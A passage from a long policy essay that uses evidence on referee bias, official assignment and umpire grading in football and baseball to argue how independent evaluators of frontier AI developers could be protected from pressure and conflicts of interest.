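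Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, examined how much time referees added to 750 matches in Spain's top league. In close matches, referees added less time when the home team was ahead and more when it was behind. They showed no such bias when the score wasn't close, and the bias changed when the rewards for winning increased. Carelessness about time would not produce this pattern.

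Garicano and colleagues attributed the bias to the crowd because it varied with the crowd's size and composition. It grew with attendance but shrank when a larger share of seats was filled, which suggested that more visiting supporters had come. In Germany, Dohmen (2008) found that referees seemed less biased at grounds with a running track between the stands and the pitch, perhaps because the distance weakened the crowd's pressure.

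Audiences outside the stadium may also sway referees. A Brazilian study by Rocha and colleagues (2013), cited in Reade, Schreyer and Singleton's *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias* (2022), found the added-time bias more common in televised matches.

Clubs with large crowds or running tracks differ from other clubs in many other ways, which weakens all of these comparisons. Békés, Borza and Fleck point out in *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (2024) that none of Germany's top teams has a track, so Dohmen may have been comparing strong clubs with weaker ones. A better test would compare the same clubs at the same grounds with and without a crowd.

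### Empty stadiums

Italy provided such a test in 2007, when hooligan violence in Sicily led to new safety requirements and some matches went ahead without spectators. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2010) studied 21 of them. With spectators present, referees punished the home team less harshly than the visitors, and without spectators they punished it more harshly. Leitner and Richlan (2021), in *No Fans–No Pressure*, report that this held for fouls, yellow cards and red cards alike. (A yellow card is a formal caution, and a second one in the same match sends the player off.)

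Twenty-one matches is a small sample. Reade and colleagues compared 160 matches played behind closed doors in Italian, French and European competitions between 2002 and early 2020 with more than 33,000 matches played in front of fans. Their averages can serve as a worked example of a method called difference-in-differences.

| Yellow cards per match | With fans | Without fans |
|---|---|---|
| Away team | 2.28 | 1.90 |
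| Home team | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Gap (away minus home) | 0.35 | −0.03 |

The first two differences are the gaps in the bottom row. With fans, visitors received about a third of a card more than the home team, and without fans the two were almost level. Subtracting the gap with fans from the gap without them gives −0.03 − 0.35 = −0.38. Playing without fans was therefore associated with a shift of 0.38 cards per match against the home team.

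Comparing the gaps protects against anything that affects both teams equally. If referees showed both teams fewer cards when a stadium was quiet, each team's cards might fall by 0.38, but the gap would stay at 0.35 and the method would correctly give a change of zero. The method fails if something other than the crowd affects only one team, for example if the visitors in the closed matches happened to be unusually well behaved.

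To deal with that problem, Reade and colleagues compared 97 of the closed matches with 183 others between the same clubs at the same grounds within two years, adjusting for the teams' form and the referee. Visitors still received about 20% fewer cards without fans. That result was clear, but the change in the gap was less certain. It was 0.35 cards in the main comparison but fell to 0.23, too small to distinguish from chance, when the researchers also allowed for lasting differences between pairs of clubs.

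The pandemic produced a much larger sample. *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2021) covers 6,481 matches from 23 leagues in 17 countries, 1,498 of them without spectators. It draws mainly on the 2019/20 season because rules and refereeing instructions change from year to year, and the arrival of VAR might alter home bias. Without spectators, the gap in yellow cards moved against the home team by 0.36 of a card. Adjusting for the teams, the referee and ordinary variation in attendance reduced this to 0.32, with a margin of error of about 0.14. About two-thirds of the change came from fewer cards for visitors and the rest from more cards for home teams.

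The effect varied by country. It was almost half a card in Germany, but Bryson and colleagues could not detect it in six countries that let small crowds back in. Most of those countries had modest crowds to begin with. Ordinary variation in attendance also had no clear effect on the gap, so having a crowd at all may matter more than its exact size. *Effects of crowd size on referee decisions*, an older study of 857 FA Cup matches, partly supports this. Home players became less likely to receive a yellow card as crowds grew, but the effect was weaker for the largest crowds.

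It is harder to show that empty stadiums changed who won. Home teams won 36% of the 160 closed matches in the sample, compared with 46% of matches with fans, but much of that difference disappeared once Reade and colleagues allowed for team quality. Bryson and colleagues found no clear effect on results within the 2019/20 season. When they added earlier seasons, they found 7 to 9 percentage points fewer home wins, but they advise caution because much else changes between seasons. Most of the 21 published studies of pandemic football that Reade and colleagues reviewed did report a weaker home advantage. A third of a yellow card rarely decides a match, so referees could be clearly biased without much visible effect on results. For the same reason, anyone checking an AI adjudicator for bias would have to examine its decisions rather than wait for a catastrophe.

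### Whether the players change instead

Even if all these numbers are correct, referees may not have behaved differently. Visiting players might tackle less wildly when nobody is jeering at them, and so earn fewer cards.

Reade and colleagues tested this with the matches for which they had foul counts. Visitors committed about as many fouls without fans as with them, but received roughly one card fewer for every 22 fouls. *Echoes* (Reade, Schreyer and Singleton, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also compares how the teams played. Home teams had 51.1% of possession with fans and 50.0% without, and put 35% of their shots on target with fans and 36% without. These figures suggest that play stayed much the same, but they come from only a few dozen matches without fans. Foul counts also depend on referees' decisions, so they are not an independent measure of how players behaved, and they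 don't show how bad each foul was.

Leitner and Richlan separated yellow cards by reason. They compared 641 matches from the end of the 2019/20 season, nearly all without fans, with the same rounds a year earlier. Cards for criticising the referee and for unsporting behaviour changed by similar amounts for both teams. Home teams received significantly more cards for fouls, while visitors saw no significant change. Players probably did change to some extent, though. Home teams committed 3.7% more fouls, at least as referees judged them, and other work by the same researchers found about a fifth fewer heated scenes among players, staff and officials in empty stadiums.

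The laboratory experiment is the best answer to the sceptic, because players on videotape can't react to the noise. It shows that noise can change judgements of identical play, and the stadium studies find a change in the same direction in real matches. Neither kind of evidence would be convincing alone, but together they make a strong case that audiences affect referees.

The studies disagree about whether crowds mainly make referees lenient towards the home team or harsh towards visitors. Leniency was the main effect in the laboratory and in Leitner and Richlan's matches, while harshness was the main effect in the two larger studies. This matters for AI because a developer under review has no equivalent of a visiting team, so only the leniency could carry over, and the evidence for leniency is weaker than the evidence for harshness.

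### The crowd or the host

Békés and colleagues challenged the usual account that crowds sway referees. They studied 6,667 matches from Europe's five leading leagues in which one team led by a single goal after 90 minutes. After controlling for stoppages, substitutions and many other factors, they found that referees added 13 more seconds when the home team was behind than when it was ahead. This difference hardly changed during the pandemic, when crowds were absent, although it should have disappeared if crowds were responsible.

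The researchers suggest that the pressure comes from the host club. Its staff look after the referee all day, gifts are not uncommon, and famous players argue with decisions. As evidence, they cite a bias of about 23 seconds for home teams that finished in the top six, 11 seconds for the rest, and almost 30 seconds when the top team hosted the bottom one. They doubt that career rewards explain the bias, because the more biased referees were no more likely to get prestigious European matches later.

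The paper's evidence about crowds is weaker than its conclusions imply. Closing the stadium reduced the bias by an estimated one second, but the margin of error is about ten seconds either way. The crowd therefore probably can't account for all 13 seconds, but it could account for more than half. The researchers also inferred the host's influence from its league position rather than measuring hospitality or arguments directly. *The effect of social pressure when judging favorites and underdogs*, which covers 62,923 matches in eight leagues, also used empty stadiums. It found that crowd pressure leads referees to favour strong home teams more than weak ones, so the influences of crowd and club may well combine.

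Home bias is not inevitable. Békés and colleagues cite a study by Gong (2022) that found no home bias in NBA basketball referees' incorrect calls during the last two minutes of close games, even with a crowd.

### Who the crowd would be for an AI adjudicator

None of these studies involved AI, so applying them to people who judge AI developers is an inference. That inference is most plausible where an adjudicator has to decide unclear cases near people who all want the same answer.

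Take the hypothetical developer whose pathogen filter failed in 9 of 20 attempts. An evaluator working in the developer's office has to decide whether each answer from the model would help someone make a weapon or only repeats a textbook. The engineers nearby will probably object when the evaluator marks a doubtful answer as a failure and keep quiet when one passes. Like a home crowd, they are worth listening to, because they know the model well, but they speak up for only one side. If the evaluator gives in on two doubtful answers, the count falls from 9 failures to 7, and the filter passes under a policy that allows failure in up to 40% of attempts.

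Evaluators of AI developers may be less biased than football referees because they have weeks rather than seconds to decide. Nevill and colleagues cite research showing that people rely most on whatever is most noticeable when they are short of time. But evaluators may also work with the same engineers for months and need their help every day, whereas referees leave after the match. If Békés and colleagues are right about hosts, that familiarity could matter more than any public outcry.

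Other audiences would be further away. Investors are unlikely to meet the evaluator, but they can make the cost of a delay clear through the company's executives. Users may complain loudly if a ruling takes away a model they like, and few will know what danger the ruling was meant to prevent. If the Brazilian finding about television applies more widely, both groups could still sway the evaluator from a distance.

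Safety campaigners are the main group likely to protest against a lenient ruling. They could offset some of the pressure from the developer, much as dividing the seats at a cup final between both sets of supporters balances the crowd. However, the campaigners would be outside the building and would usually see only the redacted report, so the pressure from the two sides would be far from equal. Even equal pressure would not make rulings accurate, since an adjudicator could still be too lenient with one developer and too strict with the next.

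The government of the day could press the adjudicator to be stricter if it was more worried about a disaster, or more lenient if it was more worried about falling behind another country. Its disapproval would also matter more than a crowd's if it could revoke the adjudicator's licence.

### Judging away from the developer's premises

Nevill and colleagues asked whether officials who review replays should sit in a soundproof booth. The equivalent for AI would be for adjudicators to make their rulings away from the developer's offices. This looks worthwhile whichever side is right about added time, because it would keep adjudicators away from both the noise and the developer's hospitality.

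Collecting all the evidence from a distance would be harder. Some of it may exist only on the developer's machines, and under the FRONTIER Act a developer could require compliance auditors to read documents on its premises. The embedded evaluators that Amodei favours would probably see more than a visiting auditor, but they would spend all day among people who want the model released.

Dividing the work between auditors on site and judges elsewhere could preserve most of the benefits of both. The auditors would gather the transcripts and logs, and the judges would assess them, if possible without knowing which developer they came from. The developer's engineers could still explain why an answer is harmless, but only in writing and after the judges had recorded a first opinion, so that any change of mind would be visible. However, the judges would depend on what the auditors chose to send,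 and pressure on site could affect that choice.

An adjudicator could measure the problem by repeating the Nevill experiment. It would give the same transcripts to two randomly chosen groups of evaluators and let only one group hear the developer's comments. A difference between the groups would show that the comments had an effect, though some of that effect might be legitimate, since the developer will sometimes be right. Independent experts could examine the answers on which the groups differed. The adjudicator would need many judgements, because Nevill and colleagues had 1,880 (40 referees each judging 47 challenges) and only just detected a 15.5% difference. Even a body that rules on only a few releases a year could collect enough judgements by using transcripts.

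### Sending the report to everyone at once

The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to report to the government and the developer at the same time. This stops the developer from negotiating over a draft, and it also gives the IVO a second reader who may disapprove of leniency.

The rule would do little about pressure before the report is finished. An IVO's staff could spend up to six months with the developer's engineers, who would learn most of the findings as they arose and could argue about them. The rule also wouldn't remove the fear of disapproval, because the IVO would know while writing that its client would read the report and could later hire a different IVO.

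Simultaneous delivery also has a drawback, because a developer may have good reason to object to a draft that misreads a log or describes an old version of the model. The IVO could accept written factual corrections before it finishes the report, then send them to the government with the report and a note of what it changed. The government could then see whether the developer had corrected errors or persuaded the IVO to abandon its conclusions. This protection would be weakest when the government was impatient for the model's release, because it and the developer would then want the same answer.

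## Who appoints, pays and assigns officials

The people who hire officials, assign them to contests and decide whether to offer them more or better ones can put pressure on them throughout their careers, whereas a crowd can do so only for an afternoon. The worst refereeing scandal in Italian football concerned the assignment of referees to matches, and hardly any of the alleged influence involved paying them.

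### Two ways to employ an official

In English professional football, one company appoints, pays and assigns officials. Pro Ref, long known as Professional Game Match Officials Limited (PGMOL), dates from 2001. The FA, the Premier League and the English Football League, which runs the three divisions below the Premier League, are its members and fund it. Leading referees have full-time contracts with a salary and match fees. The company's managers choose officials for each round of matches, assess them afterwards, and decide who gets the biggest games and who drops to a lower division.

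Referees below the top level have traditionally kept other jobs and earned a fee per match. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court considered a tax dispute about these part-time referees. Their terms let either side cancel an appointment before the match without penalty. A referee on such terms has little protection if a manager stops offering matches.

Major League Baseball (MLB) in North America also employs its umpires centrally, and its 30 clubs jointly own the league. But the umpires have a union that negotiates pay and conditions with the league, and a dismissed umpire can take the case to an outside arbitrator.

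The union has not always been effective. Fifty-seven umpires announced in 1999 that they would resign together to force the league to negotiate. The league hired replacements and let 22 of the umpires go, but an arbitrator later ordered it to take nine back. The union collapsed and a new one replaced it.

The league still decides who becomes a crew chief and who works the World Series. The umpire Ángel Hernández sued over both in 2017, alleging racial discrimination. He lost, but the league had to explain its choices in court.

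| Decision | English football | Major League Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires? | A company that the FA and two leagues control | The league, under a union agreement |
| Who assigns? | The company's managers | The league's staff |
| Who decides on better work? | The company's managers | The league's staff |
| Who can overturn a dismissal? | Ordinary employment tribunals | An arbitrator, under the union agreement |

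In baseball, as in England, no single club controls the officials, but their employer could still pressure them for its own reasons. A union helps protect them from that pressure, though it also makes a poor umpire harder to remove.

A second employer can undo some of this separation. In September 2023 several English officials travelled to the United Arab Emirates to officiate a league match, days before returning to the Premier League. The owner of Manchester City is the UAE's vice-president, so the trip gave rival supporters a reason for suspicion, though nobody has shown that it affected a decision.

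### What salaries changed

Until 2001, Premier League referees were part-timers paid a fee for each match. The leading ones then began to receive a yearly retainer as well. In *Favouritism and Financial Incentives* (2008), Neil Rickman and Robert Witt treated this change as a natural experiment. They expected favouritism to shrink because a referee with a good salary has more to lose from a reputation for bias. Before the change, referees added more time in close matches when the home team was behind, the same pattern that Garicano and colleagues found in Spain. Rickman and Witt found no evidence of this favouritism after the change.

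This result fits the theory, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show that salaries caused it. PGMOL started at the same time as the salaries and brought regular training and closer assessment. Referees who knew someone would study their matches might have become more careful whatever they were paid. A bias can also become too small to detect in a sample without disappearing.

A comparison group would help, as it did in the studies of empty stadiums. *Do Salaries Improve Worker Performance?* (Alex Bryson, Babatunde Buraimo and Rob Simmons, 2011) uses one, because only some English referees moved to salaried contracts. Those who moved improved relative to those who did not. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each referee with his own earlier record, so the company's giving contracts to better referees does not fully explain it.

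The study could not determine what caused the result. Salaried referees had higher incomes, a career to protect and more training, and any of these might explain it. An adjudicator for AI developers that paid similar salaries but didn't provide the training might therefore get little benefit from the expense.

Salaries don't seem to eliminate bias entirely either. Békés and colleagues found the 13-second bias in much more recent matches from Europe's five leading leagues, including English matches with salaried referees. But their figure pools the leagues, so the bias in England could be smaller.

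### Assignments as reward and punishment

In 2006, in the scandal Italians call Calciopoli, newspapers printed transcripts of phone calls that investigators had intercepted during the 2004/05 season. Luciano Moggi, the general manager of Juventus, had been discussing referees with one of the two men who assigned them to matches in Serie A, Italy's top league. Sporting tribunals took two league titles from Juventus, moved the club down a division, and punished Milan, Fiorentina, Lazio and Reggina. A court in Naples convicted Moggi in 2011, but Italy's highest court ended the main case in 2015 because the statute of limitations had expired. Moggi denies wrongdoing.

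The alleged scheme did not depend on paying referees. Big matches bring a referee higher earnings, attention and eventually a place on FIFA's international list. A referee who believes that Juventus influences assignments will see a career risk in giving a penalty against Juventus, even if nobody at the club has contacted him. One cooperative assigner could affect many referees this way, and it would be hard to prove that any of them had done more than make a mistake.

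Italy was already using a partial lottery. The two assigners sorted matches and referees into grades and drew lots within each grade. The draw offered limited protection, because the assigners still decided which referees were eligible for a given match when they set the grades.

*Match Rigging and the Career Concerns of Referees* (Tito Boeri and Battista Severgnini, 2011) used the inquiry's records and found evidence that career concerns helped explain the rigging. This evidence is less precise than the evidence on added time, because it comes from one scandal in one league and because intercepted phone calls are a better guide to what club executives wanted than to why a referee made a decision. But it supports the view that control over someone's next job can influence their decisions as a bribe would.

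Spain's current case concerns more than €7 million that Barcelona paid between 2001 and 2018 to companies linked to José María Enríquez Negreira, an administrator who was vice-president of the committee in charge of Spanish refereeing. Prosecutors filed a complaint in March 2023, alleging that the club had sought favourable treatment from referees. Barcelona denies this and says it was buying technical reports on refereeing and young players from an outside consultant, as other clubs do.

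In 2024 an appeal court in Barcelona dropped a bribery charge because Negreira was not a public official, but the investigation into sporting corruption continued. At the end of 2025 an investigating judge was still hearing witnesses, and no court had found that any referee had favoured the club.

The extent of Negreira's power over referees' careers is also in dispute. But even if Barcelona's account is true, a senior member of the refereeing committee had a competing club as a client for 17 years. A rule against such arrangements could be enforced without proof that a referee had changed a decision.

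Careful assignment can also miss ties between individuals. In the Champions League, Europe's main club competition, UEFA does not assign referees to matches involving clubs from their own country. But many players work abroad, so an Italian referee may have to judge an Italian who plays for a Spanish club. Bryson Pope and Nolan Pope (2015), in *Own-Nationality Bias*, found that players received about 10% more favourable foul calls when the referee shared their nationality. Figure skating does much less to prevent conflicts of interest, since national federations choose the judges who mark their own skaters.

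### When leniency pays

Now suppose that a developer has hired an IVO, which finds a weakness that it could either report firmly or play down. Playing it down raises the chance that the developer will renew the contract. Call that increase *s*, and let *V* be the value of the future fees. There is also a probability *q* that someone will expose the leniency, in which case the IVO loses *L* in fees, reputation and perhaps its licence. An IVO that cared only about money would be lenient whenever

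*sV* > *qL*.

If *s* = 0.3, *V* = $20 million, *q* = 0.05 and *L* = $50 million, leniency brings an expected gain of 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million and an expected loss of 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million. The IVO therefore has an expected net gain of $3.5 million from playing down the weakness. Honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure rose above 12% or the loss rose above $120 million.

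If a neutral body assigns the IVO's next client and ignores the previous client's opinion of the IVO, *s* is zero. Leniency then brings the IVO no expected gain but still carries an expected loss of $2.5 million, even though the fee is unchanged.

The numbers are invented, and most people who check AI models are not trying to maximise fees. But the incentive can have an effect even if no IVO makes this calculation. Suppose half of all IVOs are strict and half are lenient, and each reports what it believes. If developers renew lenient IVOs' contracts more often, the lenient ones will have most of the work after a few years.

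The formula also explains why a large penalty may not be enough. A commenter on an essay about outside assessment, written by Buck of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares assessors' position with that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen lost its worldwide business after the energy company collapsed in 2001. For the firm, *L* was far larger than the fees from one client. But much more of the income and standing of the partners on the Enron account depended on that client, and exposure may have seemed unlikely to them.

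### The same test with real auditors

The best evidence on neutral assignment comes from outside sport. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept this system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

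Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the choice of firms alone doesn't explain the improvement. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because the regulator had become likely to learn of high readings.

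In the formula, random assignment and central payment reduced *s*, while the repeat measurements (back-checks) raised *q*. The experiment changed all three together, so it can't show how well any one of them would have worked alone. This matters for AI because random assignment would be much easier to copy than back-checks. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again, but someone repeating an assessment of an AI model might get the same test results and still disagree with the first assessor about whether the risk was acceptable.

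Back-checks also address a weakness of neutral assignment. An auditor with *s* = 0 has no reason to flatter the plant, but also has no client to please with good work, so the auditor could submit a careless report and still get the next assignment.

### Who chooses matters more than who pays

An AI evaluator can have an incentive to please developers even when they pay it no fees. Donations fund METR, but developers give it access to their models and computing credits for using them. In early 2026 it studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company could leave the study silently at any point before approving the release of its information. In some cases METR also "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It attributes the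 exit option, and its restraint in contesting redactions, to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. Leaving out a weak claim may also be good practice. But here *V* is the value of getting access again, which a developer can withhold even from an evaluator it has never paid. Redwood is less exposed to this pressure. Buck writes that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Redwood probably sees less as a result of that independence.

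More access could make the problem worse, because an evaluator that sees more has more to lose if the developer does not invite it back. In October METR became one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published three weeks later, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had secured the right to reveal that redactions had been made.

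Current standards mostly cover payment and ownership. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers neither own nor govern their evaluators. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings, and other significant business between developer and evaluator. Accenture is an awkward case under the last condition because it and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude. The letter still leaves the choice of evaluator to the developer, so an evaluator could meet every condition and have a large *s*.

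The White House accord of 29 September, in which developers promised to bring in outside assessors, is vaguer. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it does not specify who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check the accord for these omissions.

The FRONTIER Act would also leave the choice to the developer. The AI Frontiers essay objects to both the choice and the payment, but the formula suggests that the choice does more harm.

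*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so developers would not choose their own. Industry fees would pay for the system. If the clearinghouse ignored developers' opinions of their past auditors, *s* would fall almost to zero, as in Gujarat. However, the fees would be voluntary, and a developer that disliked its auditors could stop contributing, so every auditor in the pool would have a small reason to keep it happy.

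A compulsory levy would remove that reason. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Spreading the cost this widely would reduce any one developer's financial leverage but not eliminate it, since the largest suppliers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build models themselves or own stakes in companies that do.

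A levy does little by itself, though. If each developer still chose which IVO received the levy money, *s* would still be 0.3, *V* would still be $20 million, and the IVO would still gain $3.5 million by being lenient. An independent non-profit would run the pooled fund for assessors described in Tech Policy Press, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund's value as a safeguard would also depend on whether the non-profit or the developer matched assessors to companies.

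| Arrangement | Gain in renewal chance from leniency (*s*) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | High | Only exposure and its cost deter leniency |
| Developer chooses, levy pays | High | The same |
| Clearinghouse assigns, opt-in fees pay | Low | Unhappy developers can leave |
| Clearinghouse assigns, levy pays | Lowest | Whoever controls the clearinghouse controls the work |

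Calciopoli is relevant to the last row. If an assigner controls every auditor's next job, developers and politicians have a strong reason to cultivate the assigner. A clearinghouse would also have to sort auditors by expertise, because a specialist in pathogens should not be judging defences against cyberattacks. If only two firms qualified for a certain kind of audit, the definition of "qualified" would affect who was chosen far more than the draw would. It would therefore be sensible for one group to define the pools in advance and another to run the draw, with a public record of both. Clearinghouse staff should not have developers as clients, even for technical reports.

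### Can exposure and licence loss do the job instead?

Supporters of competing IVOs can reasonably reply that developers could keep their choice of IVO as long as the government made leniency risky enough. An IVO that lost its licence would lose all its clients at once, and rivals hoping to win those clients would have a motive to expose its leniency.

The figures above can test this. Suppose the IVO has five clients worth $20 million each, so losing its licence would cost it $100 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $5 million, still less than the $6 million gain from leniency. Now suppose the government orders a second assessment of one report in five, and these assessments catch leniency half the time. The chance of exposure rises from 5% to 14.5%. The expected loss then exceeds the gain, at $7.25 million if exposure costs the IVO the original $50 million and $14.5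 million if it also costs the IVO its licence.

So the reply can work, and the FRONTIER Act's provisions for extra assessments and for revoking a licence supply some of what it needs. But the bill does not require a regular number of second assessments, and rivals would have trouble exposing a lenient report that they could read only in redacted form. Competition also affects both sides of the formula, since it raises *s* by making a strict IVO easier to replace.

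Small IVOs are the hardest to deter. A new firm with one client and few other assets can't lose much more than the value of that client. If *L* is about equal to *V*, leniency is profitable whenever *s* is greater than *q*, and a 30-point improvement in the chance of renewal is larger than any likely chance of exposure. The bill would also give every licensed IVO immunity from most lawsuits, which would further reduce the potential loss.

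Neutral assignment avoids the need to estimate any of this. It also has drawbacks, including that a new auditor must learn a developer's systems from the beginning. If Congress preferred to let developers choose their auditors, the most useful addition would be frequent second assessments by an IVO that the developer did not pick.

### Staff who come from developers and may go back

The people who write an adjudicator's reports can have different interests from the firm, which the analysis so far has treated as a single actor. Thomas gives roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for hiring a good AI engineer. At that salary, an evaluator who earns $400,000 a year would make an extra $1.8 million over three years at the developer under assessment. If the evaluator wants to work there, a friendly report that raises the chance of an offer by ten percentage points has an expected value of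 $180,000 to them. A 5% chance of being exposed and losing $1 million in earnings has an expected cost of $50,000. Neutral assignment could eliminate the firm's gain from leniency without changing the evaluator's expected gain or cost.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed the talks itself. But under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators state only whether they *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, and the correct answer was "No". Bak-Coleman also describes a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI. The checklist for that report did not mention the earlier job.

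There is no evidence that either person softened a finding. A former employee may be harsher than a stranger, and will usually know where to look for problems. Bak-Coleman objects to the rule, which is weaker than those in other fields. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

The same weakness appears at the level of organisations. The Forum's standard bars the developer under assessment from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A referee who owned shares in Everton would not be a neutral choice for a Liverpool match, whichever team the shares might lead the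 referee to favour.

English football largely avoids this problem because refereeing has its own career ladder. Referees start in amateur leagues and move up through the divisions, and very few have played for a top club or will later work for one. People who assess frontier models have no similar ladder, since most of the relevant experience comes from building or testing those models at a developer. Even advocates of auditing have financial ties to that workforce. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI's donors include current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers.

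A complete ban on former employees would therefore exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Thomas proposes that the regulator hire full-time staff, who would become loyal to it, and that developers lend experts to the committees that draft its rules. These experts would keep the rules up to date, but they would also be writing rules for an employer they would soon rejoin.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave the details to regulation. The rules would have to require IVOs to audit their own personnel and leadership for independence from the AI industry, and the lead partner on each assessment would certify that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The effect would depend on whether the regulations counted recent jobs or possible future job offers as conflicts.

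According to Bak-Coleman, when the two main US cardiology associations write joint guidelines, a panellist with a relevant commercial tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A similar compromise would suit AI. An adjudicator could let a developer's recent employee explain the developer's systems and suggest where to look, while people without such ties made the ruling.

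The adjudicator also needs a rule for evaluators who leave to work for developers. It could require evaluators to report any job approach from a developer at once, withdraw from that developer's case, and wait a year or two before taking a job there. A waiting period makes the future job less valuable without forbidding it. It also makes the evaluator's present job less attractive, so the adjudicator would probably have to pay more, and perhaps keep paying people while they waited.

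## Grading officials and publishing their decisions

An official with no reason to favour anyone can still be bad at the job, so whoever assigns the work needs a way to find out. Most grading schemes have four parts: a benchmark (an account of the correct decision), a comparison between the benchmark and the official's decision, a score that combines many comparisons, and a consequence for the official's pay or future matches. Sports differ most in their benchmarks, and an adjudicator of AI developers would also have the most trouble with this part.

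### Three ways to decide what was correct

Baseball's benchmark is a measurement. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire has to say whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate that reaches from the batter's knees to the middle of the torso. A pitch through the zone is a strike, which counts against the batter, and any other pitch is a ball. Cameras track every pitch, so a computer can check every call. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, MLB's umpires got a record 92.83% of these calls right in 2025. (Since 2026 teams have also been able to challenge calls during a game, and the tracking system overturned 54% of the challenged calls, as Blum (2026), in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, reports.)

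No instrument can recognise a foul in basketball, so the NBA relies on people to grade its referees. Since 2015 it has published Last Two Minute reports, in which league reviewers watch the end of each close game on video and mark the referees' calls and non-calls as correct or incorrect. The Premier League's Key Match Incidents panel, which voted three to two on the Liverpool penalty, decides by majority whether a decision was correct.

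| Scheme | Benchmark | What gets a grade | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLB pitch tracking | The measured position of the ball | Every pitch that the batter lets go | The league, within limits agreed with the umpires' union |
| NBA Last Two Minute reports | The judgement of league reviewers | The last two minutes of close games | The league |
| Premier League panel | A majority of five people | Major incidents | The Premier League and Pro Ref, which agree on the incidents |

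In all three sports, the officials' employer decides the consequences of a poor grade. But MLB agreed with its umpires not to hire or fire anyone based on the technology alone, according to *Umpire Analytics* (Mills, 2017).

The Premier League's panel approved 78% of the decisions in the Liverpool round. The panel sees only major incidents, many of them doubtful, while baseball umpires are graded on every pitch the batter doesn't swing at, and most of those are easy. FanGraphs puts umpires' accuracy at 82.2% on pitches within a ball's width of the edge of the zone and 99.73% on all others. The panel's figure therefore doesn't show that football referees are worse than baseball umpires. A published score for an AI adjudicator would also mean little without some account of how difficult the cases were.

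### Officials adapt to the grade

The league doesn't use FanGraphs' figure. It forgives misses close to the edge of the zone, and Mills calls the league "rather cagey" about its exact method. In a December 2024 labour agreement, the league and the union cut this margin from two inches to three-quarters of an inch, according to CBS Sports' *MLB changed its evaluation of umpires*. CBS Sports describes the old margin as covering both sides of the zone's edge, but FanGraphs' *Strike Zone Update Part 2* says it covered only pitches outside the zone. If FanGraphs is right, an umpire in doubt used to be safer calling a strike, and the new rule removed that advantage.

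Umpires called more balls in 2025. Their accuracy rose on pitches outside the zone and fell by 1.7 percentage points on pitches inside it. Pitchers and catchers complained, but the change helped the umpires' overall score because 68% of the calls concern pitches outside the zone. The fall on the other 32% lowered overall accuracy by 0.32 × 1.7 = 0.54 points, which a gain of 0.8 points outside the zone is enough to offset.

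An AI adjudicator could raise its score in the same way. If 90% of the releases it judged were adequately safe, it could be 90% accurate by approving everything, including every dangerous model. Whoever grades it should therefore publish separate error rates for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and give more weight to wrong approvals.

### Umpires with and without cameras

Baseball introduced tracking gradually, which gave economists a natural experiment. An early system called QuesTec was installed in a few ballparks in 2001 and eventually in 13. Umpires received a disc of their calls, and one umpire, Jerry Crawford, said he threw his in the trash. Umpires still had a reason to care about the system, because the league considered an umpire substandard if more than 10% of his calls differed from QuesTec's.

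*Strike Three* (2011), by Christopher Parsons, Johan Sulaeman and two colleagues, examined whether pitchers got more strikes from umpires of their own race or ethnicity. It covered 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008, of which umpires had to call 1.89 million. Southern Methodist University, where Sulaeman worked, published the main results.

| Change in the chance of a called strike when umpire and pitcher match | Parks without cameras | Parks with cameras |
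|---|---|---|
| Minority pitchers | +0.63 percentage points | −1.03 points |
| White pitchers | +0.25 points | −0.33 points |

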